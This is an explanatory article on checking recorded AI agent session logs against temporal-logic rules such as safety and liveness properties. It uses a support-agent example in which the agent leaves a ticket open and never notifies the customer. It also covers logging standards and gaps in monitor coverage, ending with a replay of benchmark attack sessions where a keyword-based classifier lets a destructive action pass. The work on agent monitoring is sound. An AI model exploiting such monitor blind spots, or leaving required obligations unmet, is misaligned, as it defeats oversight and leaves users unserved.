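# Checking eventuality and liveness properties on recorded AI agent sessions

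## What are eventuality properties, and how are they stated over an agent's log?

An eventuality property requires that something happen later in a run, such as "every opened ticket is closed" or "the customer is notified". "No refund before approval" is a different kind of rule, because an agent can keep it by doing nothing. Computer scientists worked out the theory of both kinds in the 1970s and 1980s, for programs that run several processes at once. Researchers now apply it to the recorded sessions of AI agents, where an obligation can arise early in a session and the agent has until the end to meet it.

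### Agents, logs and runtime verification

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call functions, for example to search a database, read a file, send an email or issue a refund. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a framework for checking whether agents follow a procedure, describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step the model produces reasoning and proposes a call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. The environment executes the call and returns a result, which is added to the model's context before the next step begins. The harness is the software around the model that passes on the calls, records them and can refuse them.

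The log of a finished session contains the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) treat this log as the agent's whole observable behaviour. Their checks use only the log and place no constraint on the model's internal reasoning. Each check runs on a trace, the finite, ordered sequence of events that a program extracts from one log. In Elkoussy and Perez's version, each event is a tool call with its name, arguments, result and position.

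One small trace will serve as the running example. A support agent handles a customer's complaint in seven events, with positions that count from 0:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | open(A) | lookup | open(B) | approve | refund | close(B) | final answer |

The agent opens ticket A, looks up the order, opens ticket B, obtains an approval, issues a refund, closes ticket B and gives its final answer. The company has three rules for such sessions: no refund is issued before approval, every opened ticket is closed, and the customer is notified.

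Checking a trace against rules like these is part of runtime verification. The University of Lübeck's course description for *Runtime Verification and Testing* defines the field as the techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. Testing examines a subset of the system's behaviours, usually on inputs that the tester picks. Model checking determines whether all runs of the system satisfy the specification (Leucker 2023, lecture slides), but it usually checks a model of the system, because the real implementation is too large to check directly. The implementation may behave slightly differently from the model, as Leucker notes in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, and runtime verification can check what the implementation actually did.

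For agents, there is little practical alternative to runtime verification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes whole-system static verification as currently impractical for pipelines that contain a large language model. It presents runtime verification as complementary assurance, not as a replacement. Coverage is limited because the verdict applies only to the run in the log.

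### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, adds operators about time to propositional logic. Its formulas originally described infinite sequences, which suits programs meant to run forever. An agent session ends, so its log is a finite trace. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, which interprets the same language over finite traces.

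The smallest parts of a formula are atoms, basic tests that are true or false at a position, such as "this event is a call to the refund tool". *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the grammar in one line, where a is any atom:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" and "implies" are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way, F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. For a trace with n events at positions 0 to n − 1, the table gives the truth conditions of the future operators and one past operator. Those for the future operators agree with the conditions in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020).

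| Formula | True at position i when | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | i + 1 < n, and φ is true at i + 1 | there is a next event, and φ holds there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at some j with i ≤ j < n | φ holds now or at some point before the log ends |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at every j with i ≤ j < n | φ holds from here to the end |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j < n, and φ at every k with i ≤ k < j | ψ does happen, and φ holds at every event before it |
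| O φ (once) | φ is true at some j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i | φ holds now or held earlier |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. In the support session, X refund is true at position 3, because the refund occurs at position 4. F refund is true at positions 0 to 4 and false at 5 and 6. G ¬refund is true only at 5 and 6. The formula ¬approve U open(B) is true at position 0, since open(B) occurs at position 2 and no approval comes earlier. O lookup is false at position 0 and true from position 1 on.

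At the last position of a trace, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next event. A "weak next", which abbreviates ¬X ¬φ, is true there for the same reason. A log may contain no tool calls, for instance when an agent answers without using a tool. De Giacomo and colleagues allow the empty trace, on which every F formula is false and every G formula is true.

G F φ is a subtler case. Over infinite runs, it means that φ happens infinitely often. On a finite trace, F φ at the last position is equivalent to φ, so G F φ is true exactly when φ holds at the last event. Someone who writes G F report to mean "the agent keeps reporting its progress" has required only that the last event be a report. De Giacomo and Vardi warn that LTLf is less expressive than it may first appear.

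The operator O belongs to an extended language with past operators, which *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) presents for business processes. Past operators mainly make properties easier to state, rather than extending what the language can express. De Giacomo (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, reports that a version of the logic with only past operators can express the same properties as LTLf, although translating its formulas into LTLf is computationally demanding.

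### The three rules as formulas

"No refund before approval" becomes

G(refund → O approve)

Whenever a refund occurs, an approval must have occurred by then. The same rule in future operators is (¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund, which means that either no refund happens until an approval does, or no refund happens at all. It is easy to drop the second half by mistake, but ¬refund U approve alone also requires an approval to occur, so a session with neither a refund nor an approval would fail it.

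One approval followed by ten refunds satisfies the rule as written. If the company wants an approval for each refund, the formula must link each refund to its own approval through their data. Kekatos and colleagues write this kind of obligation for destructive actions such as deletions. In the notation used here, it is G ∀a.(destructive(a) → O approved(a)), which requires an earlier approval of the action a itself.

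"Every opened ticket is closed" has the same difficulty in a worse form. The obvious formula, G(open → F close), is true as soon as some closing follows the last opening, whichever ticket the agent closed. The rule needs a variable for the ticket:

for every ticket x in the trace: G(open(x) → F close(x))

Plain LTLf has no variables, but a finished trace contains finitely many tickets, so a program can write the rule out once for each ticket. In Elkoussy and Perez's method, which they call eager instantiation, a function collects the relevant values from the trace, and the checker substitutes each value into the formula and evaluates the results separately. Here the values are A and B, so the rule becomes G(open(A) → F close(A)) ∧ G(open(B) → F close(B)). When the function finds no values, a "for every" rule is true by default.

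"The customer is notified" is the shortest:

F notify

The formula doesn't specify what makes notify true. Whoever defines the atom has to decide what counts, which might be a call to an email tool or a sentence in the final answer.

The refund rule is a safety property. The other two are eventualities, and both are also liveness properties. Those classes have exact definitions.

### Safety and liveness

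Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties from liveness properties because they needed different methods of proof. He wrote that a safety property "states that something will not happen" and a liveness property "states that something must happen". His examples were that a program never stops with a wrong output (safety) and that a program with correct input does stop (liveness). He later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

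Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state forever if the program terminates, and a property as a set of executions. Their definitions amount to this:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P.

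A safety property is always violated at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

For logs, it is simpler to treat executions as finite traces and to let a "continuation" be the trace itself or any longer trace that begins with it. A session that breaks the refund rule contains a refund with no approval before it. No continuation of the trace up to that refund can satisfy the rule, because nothing the agent does later can put an approval before the refund, so the rule is a safety property. Any trace can be extended to satisfy the ticket rule by appending a closing for each open ticket, and to satisfy F notify by appending a single notification, so both are liveness properties.

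Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example. The formula ¬refund U approve forbids a refund before approval, which is a safety property, and requires that approval eventually come, which is a liveness property. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this for a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of all executions that are in P or outside S. An execution is then in P exactly when it is in both S and L. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. The theorem also holds for finite traces under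 the reading above.

The conjunction of the company's three rules is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but it splits in this way. The refund rule is its safety part, and the ticket and notification rules together can serve as its liveness part.

Liveness properties, as Alpern and Schneider define them, are not closed under intersection, so two of them can contradict each other. For example, any partial session can be extended to satisfy "the last event is a final answer" or "the last event is a logout", but no session can satisfy both. A list of eventualities therefore needs a check that some trace can satisfy them all, even when each can be satisfied on its own.

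### Eventuality is a form, liveness a class

Writers sometimes use "eventuality" and "liveness" interchangeably because their meanings are close. In his note on Lamport and Owicki's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport uses "eventuality properties" for rules by which a program that reaches a state satisfying P must thereafter reach a state satisfying one of several conditions Q. Alpern and Schneider call nearly the same thing "leads-to", meaning that any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Both descriptions concern the form of a rule, but whether the rule is a liveness property depends on which traces it admits, and its form does not determine that.

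Alpern and Schneider require that the second event in a leads-to property be possible. If a company removes its agent's tool for closing tickets but keeps the rule G(open → F close), the rule still looks like an eventuality, but the agent can satisfy it only by never opening a ticket, which is a safety property. A rule with a deadline, such as "After a refund, notify the customer within three events", also requires a later event but is not a liveness property, because a refund followed by three other events violates it permanently.

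A formula containing F can still express a pure safety property. One example is ¬(F cancel ∧ F ticket), the rule that a session must not contain both a cancellation and an issued ticket.

### Recurring patterns and the Declare language

People who write such rules usually start from existing templates. Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, has a catalogue of templates called Declare, each with a corresponding LTLf formula. Elkoussy and Perez cite it as the direct motivation for their own language. De Giacomo and colleagues sort the templates into four families: existence (a task must or must not occur, possibly a given number of times), choice (one of several tasks must occur), relation (if one task occurs, so must another) and negation (if one task occurs, another must not). Declare allows anything the constraints do not rule out, which suits agents because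 two good sessions may order their calls quite differently.

Four patterns cover most of the eventualities discussed here:

| Pattern | Example for an agent | Formula | Declare counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | every search is followed by a citation | G(search → F cite) | Response(search, cite) |
| Existence | the customer is notified | F notify | Existence(1, notify) |
| Clean-up | every opened ticket is closed | for every x: G(open(x) → F close(x)) | Response with a condition on the data |
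| Checklist | identity check, consent and summary all occur | F identity ∧ F consent ∧ F summary | several Existence constraints together |

The basic Declare templates refer only to task names, so the clean-up pattern needs an extension. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes one in which a response rule has a condition on the triggering event's data and a second condition relating that data to the answering event's data. The second condition can require both events to have the same ticket number. The rule can also set a time window for the answering event.

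Response lets one b answer several a's, so five searches followed by one citation satisfy G(search → F cite). Alternate response is stricter. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives its formula as G(a → X(¬a U b)), which requires a b after each a and before the next a. Chain response, G(a → X b), requires b to be the very next event, which is rarely sensible for an agent that may need to look something up in between. Existence(n, a) requires a to occur at least n times, so "two reviewers sign off" might become F(signoff ∧ X F signoff), provided that the atom or a further condition ensures the reviewers are different people. A checklist with a fixed order nests in the same way, as in F(identity ∧ X F(consent ∧ X F summary)).

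De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the relation family with a ticket-booking process. After paying, the customer must eventually get the ticket, which is a response constraint. The customer can get the ticket only after paying, which is a precedence constraint like the refund rule. In Declare, these two together form a succession constraint. A customer who pays must also accept the company's regulations, either before or after paying. This is a responded existence constraint, F pay → F accept.

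A rule meant to express response can easily express only responded existence because of how an atom is defined. In Elkoussy and Perez's appendix, the atom Called(t) is true at every position if tool t occurs anywhere in the trace. With that atom, G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) is true of a session whose only citation came before its only search. To check the order, the rule must use either an atom that depends on the position, which their language permits through user-defined predicates, or one of the language's built-in ordering tests.

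## When can a violation be known?

If an agent issues a refund without approval, nothing later in the session can undo the violation, but an agent that has left a ticket open may still close it. How early a checker can give a verdict therefore depends on what the rest of the run could change. The theory describes this for unfinished runs in terms of prefixes.

### Good and bad prefixes

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, take two definitions from earlier work by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Both concern a finite trace and all the infinite runs that begin with it:

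- The trace is a bad prefix for a formula if none of those runs satisfies the formula.
- The trace is a good prefix if all of them do.

Extending a bad prefix gives another bad prefix, and the same holds for good ones. A monitor can stop at the first good or bad prefix it reaches, since no later event will change the verdict.

Under the refund rule, G(refund → O approve), a prefix is bad if it contains a refund with no approval before it. An approval that comes before any refund makes the prefix good, because O approve stays true at every later event. In the support session, no event after the approval at position 3 can violate the rule.

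The good prefixes of F notify are all traces that contain a notification. F notify has no bad prefixes, since any trace without a notification can continue with one.

The ticket rule, written for a single ticket as G(open(A) → F close(A)), has no bad prefixes, because after any trace the agent can close ticket A and never touch it again. If tickets can be reopened, it has no good prefixes either, because the agent can always open ticket A again and leave it open. If they can't, any trace in which A has been closed is a good prefix for A's rule, but the rule for all tickets still has no good prefix, because the agent can always open a new ticket and leave it open.

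### Three verdicts and monitorability

Bauer and colleagues build a three-valued logic, LTL3, on these definitions. The verdict on a trace is true if the trace is a good prefix, false if it is a bad prefix, and inconclusive ("?") otherwise. They argue that two values would mislead during a run. Their example is a program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, ¬spawn U init. Until either event occurs, the rule has been neither satisfied nor violated, but a two-valued monitor would have to report one or the other.

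An LTL3 monitor for the ticket rule, G(open(A) → F close(A)), outputs "?" after every event. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, so that further monitoring is pointless. They call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Every prefix is ugly for the ticket rule, so the rule is not monitorable in this sense.

All safety properties are monitorable. After any finite trace, either every continuation satisfies the property, in which case the trace is already a good prefix, or some continuation violates it. By the definition of safety, a violating run has a bad prefix, which the monitor has either already passed or can still reach. Co-safety properties, such as F notify, are those for which every satisfying run has a good prefix. They are monitorable by the same argument with good and bad swapped.

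Some monitorable properties belong to neither class. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. Until the verdict is settled, an event with r makes the trace good, and an event with none of p, q and r makes it bad. But a run in which only q ever holds violates the formula without producing a bad prefix. Monitorability thus means only that a definite verdict always remains possible. For example, F notify is monitorable, but the monitor will report "?" forever on a run in which the agent never notifies anyone.

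Non-monitorable rules are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of real specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor consisted of a single state that reports "?" whatever happens.

### Four verdicts, event by event

A monitor that reports "?" after every event is of little use to someone watching a session, because it doesn't distinguish a session with an open ticket from one with none. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, therefore split the inconclusive verdict in two. Their logic, RV-LTL, keeps LTL3's verdict when it is definite. Otherwise it evaluates the formula on the trace so far, as if the trace were complete. The four verdicts are:

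- **permanently true:** the trace is a good prefix;
- **permanently false:** the trace is a bad prefix;
- **currently true:** undecided, but the formula would hold if the run stopped here;
- **currently false:** undecided, but the formula would fail if the run stopped here.

Bauer and colleagues call the last two verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". "Currently" is safer than "presumably" because neither verdict includes an estimate of what the agent is likely to do next.

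The next table applies the four verdicts to the support session, assuming that tickets can be reopened and that "notify" means a call to the email tool, so the final answer doesn't count as notifying.

| After event | Refund rule | Ticket A closed | Ticket B closed | F notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 open(A) | currently true | currently false | currently true | currently false |
| 1 lookup | currently true | currently false | currently true | currently false |
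| 2 open(B) | currently true | currently false | currently false | currently false |
| 3 approve | permanently true | currently false | currently false | currently false |
| 4 refund | permanently true | currently false | currently false | currently false |
| 5 close(B) | permanently true | currently false | currently true | currently false |
| 6 final answer | permanently true | currently false | currently true | currently false |
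| Session over | true | **false** | true | **false** |

The last row records only that no more events will follow, which makes the current verdicts final. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) adopt this convention for agent sessions in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. The support session satisfied the refund rule, but the agent left ticket A open and never notified the customer.

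The F notify column is "currently false" from the first event, as it would be in every session that doesn't open with a notification. An alarm triggered by that verdict would go off in nearly every session, including those in which the agent later does everything required. During a run, "currently false" is useful mainly for listing pending obligations.

For some formulas, the value on the trace so far can be final. For example, once G ¬delete is false, no later event can make it true. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking (Extended Version)* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) shows that a monitor can evaluate formulas in the safety and co-safety fragments of LTLf directly on the current trace. The ticket rule is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, so its value on an unfinished trace can change from true to false or from false to true.

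### What changes when the run is over

No log can refute a liveness property of infinite runs, because some continuation always satisfies it. A finished session can't continue, so every LTLf formula is either true or false on it. This also changes the property. The ticket rule allows the agent any finite delay over infinite runs, but over a finished session it requires the agent to close the ticket by the last event.

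The fact that the session is over has to come from somewhere, because the seven events alone don't establish it. One solution is for the harness to write an explicit end event. "The customer is notified" can then take the form

G(end → O notify)

which requires a notification to have occurred by the time the session ends. This is a safety property. A trace that reaches the end event without a notification is a bad prefix, and the violation becomes certain exactly there. The ticket rule has a similar version. Nothing about the agent has changed, and the violation becomes known no earlier than before, but the log now contains the evidence that the run is complete.

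Evaluating rules over finished traces removes the difference between F G p and G F p. Over infinite runs, F G p requires p to hold continuously from some point on, whereas G F p only requires p to keep recurring. A run that alternates between p and not-p therefore satisfies G F p and violates F G p. On a finite trace, both formulas are true exactly when p holds at the last event. For F G p, if p holds at the last event, then G p is true there, which makes F G p true of the whole trace. If p fails at the last event, then G p is false at every position, since G p requires p to hold at every event from that position through the last.

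Suppose the company wants a research agent to keep searching and reporting, and writes G F search ∧ G F report. An agent that runs forever can satisfy this formula by alternating between the two. If each event is a single tool call, no finished session with at least one event can satisfy it, because the last event would have to be both a search and a report. If someone copies such a formula from a textbook on non-terminating systems, every such session will fail the check.

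De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, a logic for finite traces that they say adds considerable expressive power with essentially no extra computation. But no logic can recover this distinction on finite traces, since no finite trace contains infinitely many reports. Whoever writes the rule has to define "keeps reporting" for sessions that end, for example by requiring that any three consecutive events include a report.

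### Strong and weak "next"

That last rule looks easy to write:

G(report ∨ X report ∨ X X report)

The formula fails on the three-event trace report, lookup, lookup, even though its only three consecutive events include a report. At the final lookup, both "next" terms are false because no event follows, so the formula requires the last event to be a report. With weak next, written N, the rule becomes G(report ∨ N report ∨ N N report). N φ is true when there is no next event, so incomplete windows at the end of the trace don't violate the rule, and the example passes.

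Finite traces need both operators. Over infinite runs there is only one kind of "next", and it gives two standard equivalences for evaluating F and G one event at a time:

F φ = φ ∨ X F φ  
G φ = φ ∧ X G φ

Bauer and colleagues point out that these make conflicting demands at the end of a finite trace. If no event follows, X F φ should be false, since whatever F promised did not happen. X G φ should be true, since there are no further events at which φ could fail. With only the strong operator, every G formula would be false on every finite trace. With only the weak one, every F formula would be true. The solution, which goes back to Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, keeps X in the first equivalence and puts N in the second:

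F φ = φ ∨ X F φ  
G φ = φ ∧ N G φ

In the ticket rule, the outer G uses weak next and the inner F uses strong next. The rule therefore doesn't apply to tickets that the agent might have opened after the session, but it counts a ticket still open at the end as a failure. The difference between weak and strong next also matters for negation, because ¬X φ is the same as N ¬φ. Replacing it with X ¬φ is harmless over infinite runs but changes the verdict at the last event of a finite one.

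### Reading a trace that was cut short

LTLf assumes that the trace is complete. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, studies finite paths that are "not necessarily maximal", meaning that the run may have continued beyond the last recorded state. Its examples include simulations, which cover only part of a run, and hardware resets.

A truncated trace can be read in three ways. The neutral reading applies the ordinary finite-trace rules to the trace as it stands. The weak reading assumes that the missing part would have supplied whatever the formula still needs. The strong reading counts a formula as true only if the recorded part already establishes it. The weak and strong readings use the ordinary rules of LTL but continue the evaluation past the end of the trace. Past the end, every formula counts as true in the weak reading, even "false",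 and every formula counts as false in the strong reading, even "true". Negation switches between the two, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly.

Suppose the log of the support session stops after the refund at position 4. The readings then give:

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| F approve | true | true | true |
| G ¬delete | true | true | false |
| F notify | true | false | false |
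| G ¬refund | false | false | false |

From top to bottom, the rows match the verdicts permanently true, currently true, currently false and permanently false. This suggests that, for a cut-off log, a checker should report a violation if the formula fails even in the weak reading, success if it holds even in the strong reading, and "unknown" otherwise.

The match isn't exact for every formula, because the weak and strong readings depend on how the formula is written. Bauer and colleagues discuss G(p ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G p because "false" never comes true. But no finite trace makes it fail in the weak reading, where "false" counts as true past the end of the trace. The policy may therefore return "unknown" where LTL3 would report a violation. This is unlikely to matter for ordinary rules, but it could affect formulas generated by a program.

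### What counts as the end of a session

A checker can treat a pending obligation as a violation only when the session is known to be over and the log is known to contain all of the session's relevant events. Agent sessions can stop in several ways, and some leave one of these facts in doubt.

| How the record stops | What is known | Pending obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, session closed | over, log complete | violation |
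| Step budget exhausted, no resumption | over, log complete | violation |
| Crash, no resumption | over, last events may be missing | violation, or unknown if a missing event could have fulfilled it |
| Interruption by a human | over, log complete | depends on the rule |
| Pause or crash, resumption possible | not over | still pending |
| Log cut off | later events may be missing | unknown |

A final answer is the clearest case, but in a conversation it may end only a turn. If the customer writes back the next morning, the agent can still close ticket A and send the notification. The same seven events fail if the company closes the session after the first answer, but the longer trace may pass if the company waits a day. Either convention is defensible, but the company has to choose one before anyone compares failure rates.

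Many harnesses cap the number of steps an agent may take. If a rule requires the agent to eventually notify the customer, a session that reaches the cap without a notification violates the rule, even if the agent was one call away from sending it. If such sessions were excluded as incomplete, an agent that repeats the same search until it reaches the cap would never fail an eventuality. It is better to record the reason for stopping next to the verdict, so that readers can separate these violations from others.

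If the harness sends an email but crashes before logging it, the trace doesn't show the notification. "Unknown" is then the right verdict for F notify unless another record, such as the mail server's, shows whether the email was sent. If the log shows that the harness crashed during an unrelated lookup with no other call in progress, the missing notification is a violation.

When a person stops the agent, the rule itself should say what happens to open obligations. If an interruption is meant to release the agent from them, the ticket rule becomes

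for every ticket x in the trace: G(open(x) → F (close(x) ∨ interrupted))

This releases every ticket open at the time, including one the agent had ignored for two hundred events. That delay may be why the person stepped in. A company may prefer to keep the original rule and report interrupted sessions separately.

Logs can also have gaps in the middle. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extends the study of truncated paths to "segmentally broken" ones, which have such gaps. A gap can make even a safety verdict uncertain. If a refund appears after a gap and the log shows no earlier approval, the approval may have happened during the gap. Other verdicts remain certain despite a gap. One recorded notification is enough to satisfy F notify, and a ticket opened after the last gap and still open at the session's recorded end is a violation.

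A checker should report "unknown" and "currently false" as separate verdicts. "Currently false" means that later events may change the verdict. "Unknown" means that the deciding events may already have happened, but the checker can't observe them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reuses the four values of RV-LTL partly to express doubt about evidence, so that a component's guess can't produce a definite refusal. Readers of such a verdict need to know which kind of doubt it expresses, because waiting for more events resolves only doubt about future events.

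### Agents that run indefinitely

Some agents, such as one that watches a mailbox or maintains a code repository, may run for months and have no last event, so their logs are always prefixes. For the ticket rule, the current verdict changes whenever the agent opens a ticket with none outstanding or closes the last open one, and it never becomes final.

A current verdict that never changes can also mislead. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that RV-LTL can report "presumably true" on every finite prefix of a run that violates the property. For example, the formula F G primary ∨ F G backup requires an agent to settle eventually on one of two databases. If every event is a query to one of the two and the agent alternates forever, each prefix ends with a query to one of them, so the formula is currently true after every event. The infinite run violates it because the agent never settles.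 Morgenstern and colleagues propose more specialised verdicts that indicate what kind of claim about the rest of the infinite run is still open. These verdicts make the monitor's output more accurate, but they can't show how the run will continue.

Operators of such agents can split the log into episodes that end, for instance one trace per customer case, from the first message to the closing of the case. Each episode is a finished trace, so LTLf applies without modification. This doesn't help if closing the case is itself the obligation, because a neglected case never ends and so never reaches the checker. A deadline works better for those obligations. "Every opened ticket is closed within 24 hours" has bad prefixes, provided that the log has timestamps and the monitor can register that time has passed without an event. The violation becomes known when the deadline expires, even if the agent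 never stops. The 24-hour limit is a policy choice, and it makes a ticket closed in the 25th hour count as a failure, although that ticket satisfies the original rule.

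## What must a session log contain?

The support session has so far been a clean list of seven events. A real log also contains messages, retries, failed calls and results that arrive out of order, and a program has to convert the whole log into positions and atoms before any formula can be applied. A mistake in this conversion can produce a wrong verdict even if the formula is right.

### From raw log to trace

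Suppose the support agent's harness wrote these records for the first three events:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | customer's message |
| 2 | model's message with two calls: c1 = create_ticket(order 17), c2 = get_order(17) |
| 3 | result of c2: order details |
| 4 | result of c1: ticket A |
| 5 | model's message with one call: c3 = create_ticket(order 17) |
| 6 | result of c3: ticket B |

In the trace, these six records become open(A), lookup and open(B).

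The program first has to collect the records that belong to the session. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines a process-mining trace as all and only the events with the same case identifier. Collecting them is harder when an agent delegates. If the support agent hands ticket A to a sub-agent with its own log, the closing may appear only in the sub-agent's log, and the ticket rule will fail on the main log. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, logs the start of each sub-agent and lets an event refer to a parent event, so a program can join the logs.

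Whoever writes the program then chooses which records count as events. The log format in *AgentTune* (2026), a training framework, has eight kinds of event: model text, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, observations of the environment, turn boundaries, rewards and memory operations. Xiao and colleagues give a position only to the agent's actions. They add a tool's result to the record of its call, and the model's inputs only update the context. This choice affects every rule that contains X. If results were separate events, the event after a refund would usually be the refund's result, so G(refund → X notify) would fail even when the agent notified the customer immediately.

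*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos et al.) keeps even less, dropping every call that its rules do not concern, such as a read-only lookup. This doesn't change the verdict on F notify, or on the ticket rule, which depends only on events that open or close a ticket. It could give the wrong verdict on "notify the customer within three events", because that rule counts the events in between.

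Tool names need a common vocabulary. One ticket system may call its function `create_ticket` and another `new_case`, and the atom `open` has to cover both. General-purpose tools are harder, because a command-line call may read or delete a file, and only the arguments show which.

The program also has to match each result to its call. In the example, the ticket number appears in the result of create_ticket, whereas a closing call would have the number among its arguments. The program must therefore use results to evaluate open(A). To evaluate close(A), it needs both the arguments and the result, because a failed call doesn't close the ticket. Likewise, a failed attempt to open a ticket creates no obligation to close one. For the refund rule, a company may prefer to count failed attempts too, since an agent that tried to issue an unapproved refund is worth investigating even if the payment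 system rejected it.

The two calls in record 2 ran in parallel, and c2 finished first. The company's rules give the same verdict whichever event comes first in the trace. The order would matter if the agent requested an approval and issued a refund in one message. If the trace follows the order in the message, the approval comes first and the refund rule holds, but the refund may have started before the approval arrived. *EffGen* logs separate timestamped events for a call's start, completion and failure, so a rule over its logs can require the approval to be complete before the refund starts. Without these times, a checker can evaluate the rule on every possible order and report "unknown" if the verdicts differ. Five parallel calls have 120 possible orders, few enough to try them all.

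Once the positions are fixed, the program evaluates the atoms. Xiao and colleagues define tests for this that check, for example, whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument, a result or the model's output matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, and how many times the agent has called a tool so far. Each test is deterministic, so the same log always gives the same values.

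Finally, the trace needs an event that marks its end. *EffGen* writes an event when the agent completes its task successfully, but the trace of a session that runs out of steps lacks that event. An end event that records why the session stopped would also cover interrupted sessions.

### What logging standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes spans, which are records of single operations such as a model call or a tool execution, and assigns each field a requirement level. An "opt-in" field stays empty unless someone turns it on.

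| What a checker needs to know | Field | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| which session | conversation identifier, on model calls | required when available |
| which tool | tool name | recommended |
| which call a result answers | call identifier | recommended if available |
| whether the call failed | error type | required if it failed |
| which ticket | arguments and result of the call | opt-in |
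| what the agent told the customer | output messages | opt-in |
| who approved an action | none | – |
| whether the session is over | none | – |

With the default settings, a log can show that the agent called the ticket tools five times without showing which tickets it opened or closed. That isn't enough to check the ticket rule. The conventions include the reason the model stopped generating, but this applies only to one response, and the session may continue after it.

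The project leaves content out because messages and arguments may contain personal data and are expensive to store. It suggests keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting references to it in the spans. A checker would then need access to both the spans and the separate storage.

The generative AI conventions are also unfinished, so the field list above may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice links to a new repository for them, which had no official release as of August 21, 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, describes the lack of a unified schema as a central open problem. It notes that few existing schemas cover all three of tool calls, messages between agents and changes in external systems.

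Logs that share a format can still differ in what their fields mean, as *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of 90 studies. For example, two harnesses may both fill in a "result" field, but one may write "success" when the email server accepts a message and the other when the server delivers it.

Wang and colleagues compare logging methods on ten criteria, two of which concern how information is captured. Some methods record from inside the agent's software, and others intercept traffic at a boundary such as the tool gateway. Interception needs no change to the agent, but an interceptor at the tool gateway misses a final answer that involves no tool call. If a sentence in that answer can count as notifying the customer, such a log can't show that the agent never did so.

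Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank, and that the data is also spread across parties who do not share it. They recommend logging less detail and monitoring high-stakes deployments more closely, and they cite the network security practice of recording only a sample of traffic.

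Sampling works for checking eventualities only if it selects whole sessions. If a harness omits some tool calls within a session, a checker can't distinguish a ticket that was never closed from one whose closing wasn't recorded. A company that can store only a tenth of its data should therefore keep every tool call from a tenth of its sessions. Rules about tool calls can still be checked if the log leaves out the model's reasoning.

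### A replay of recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how far existing logs support checking temporal rules. They converted each recorded session from three security benchmarks into a stream of typed events and checked the streams against five rules, without running an agent or a language model. For one benchmark, STAC, they exported the streams to MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with data.

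The conversion assigns a tool to a class if the tool's name contains a listed keyword. For example, a call to a tool with "delete" or "cancel" in its name counts as destructive, and a call to one with "confirm" or "approve" counts as an approval. In one STAC session, the agent called search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The first two calls produce no event, so the trace consists of an approval followed by a destructive action, and no rule is violated.

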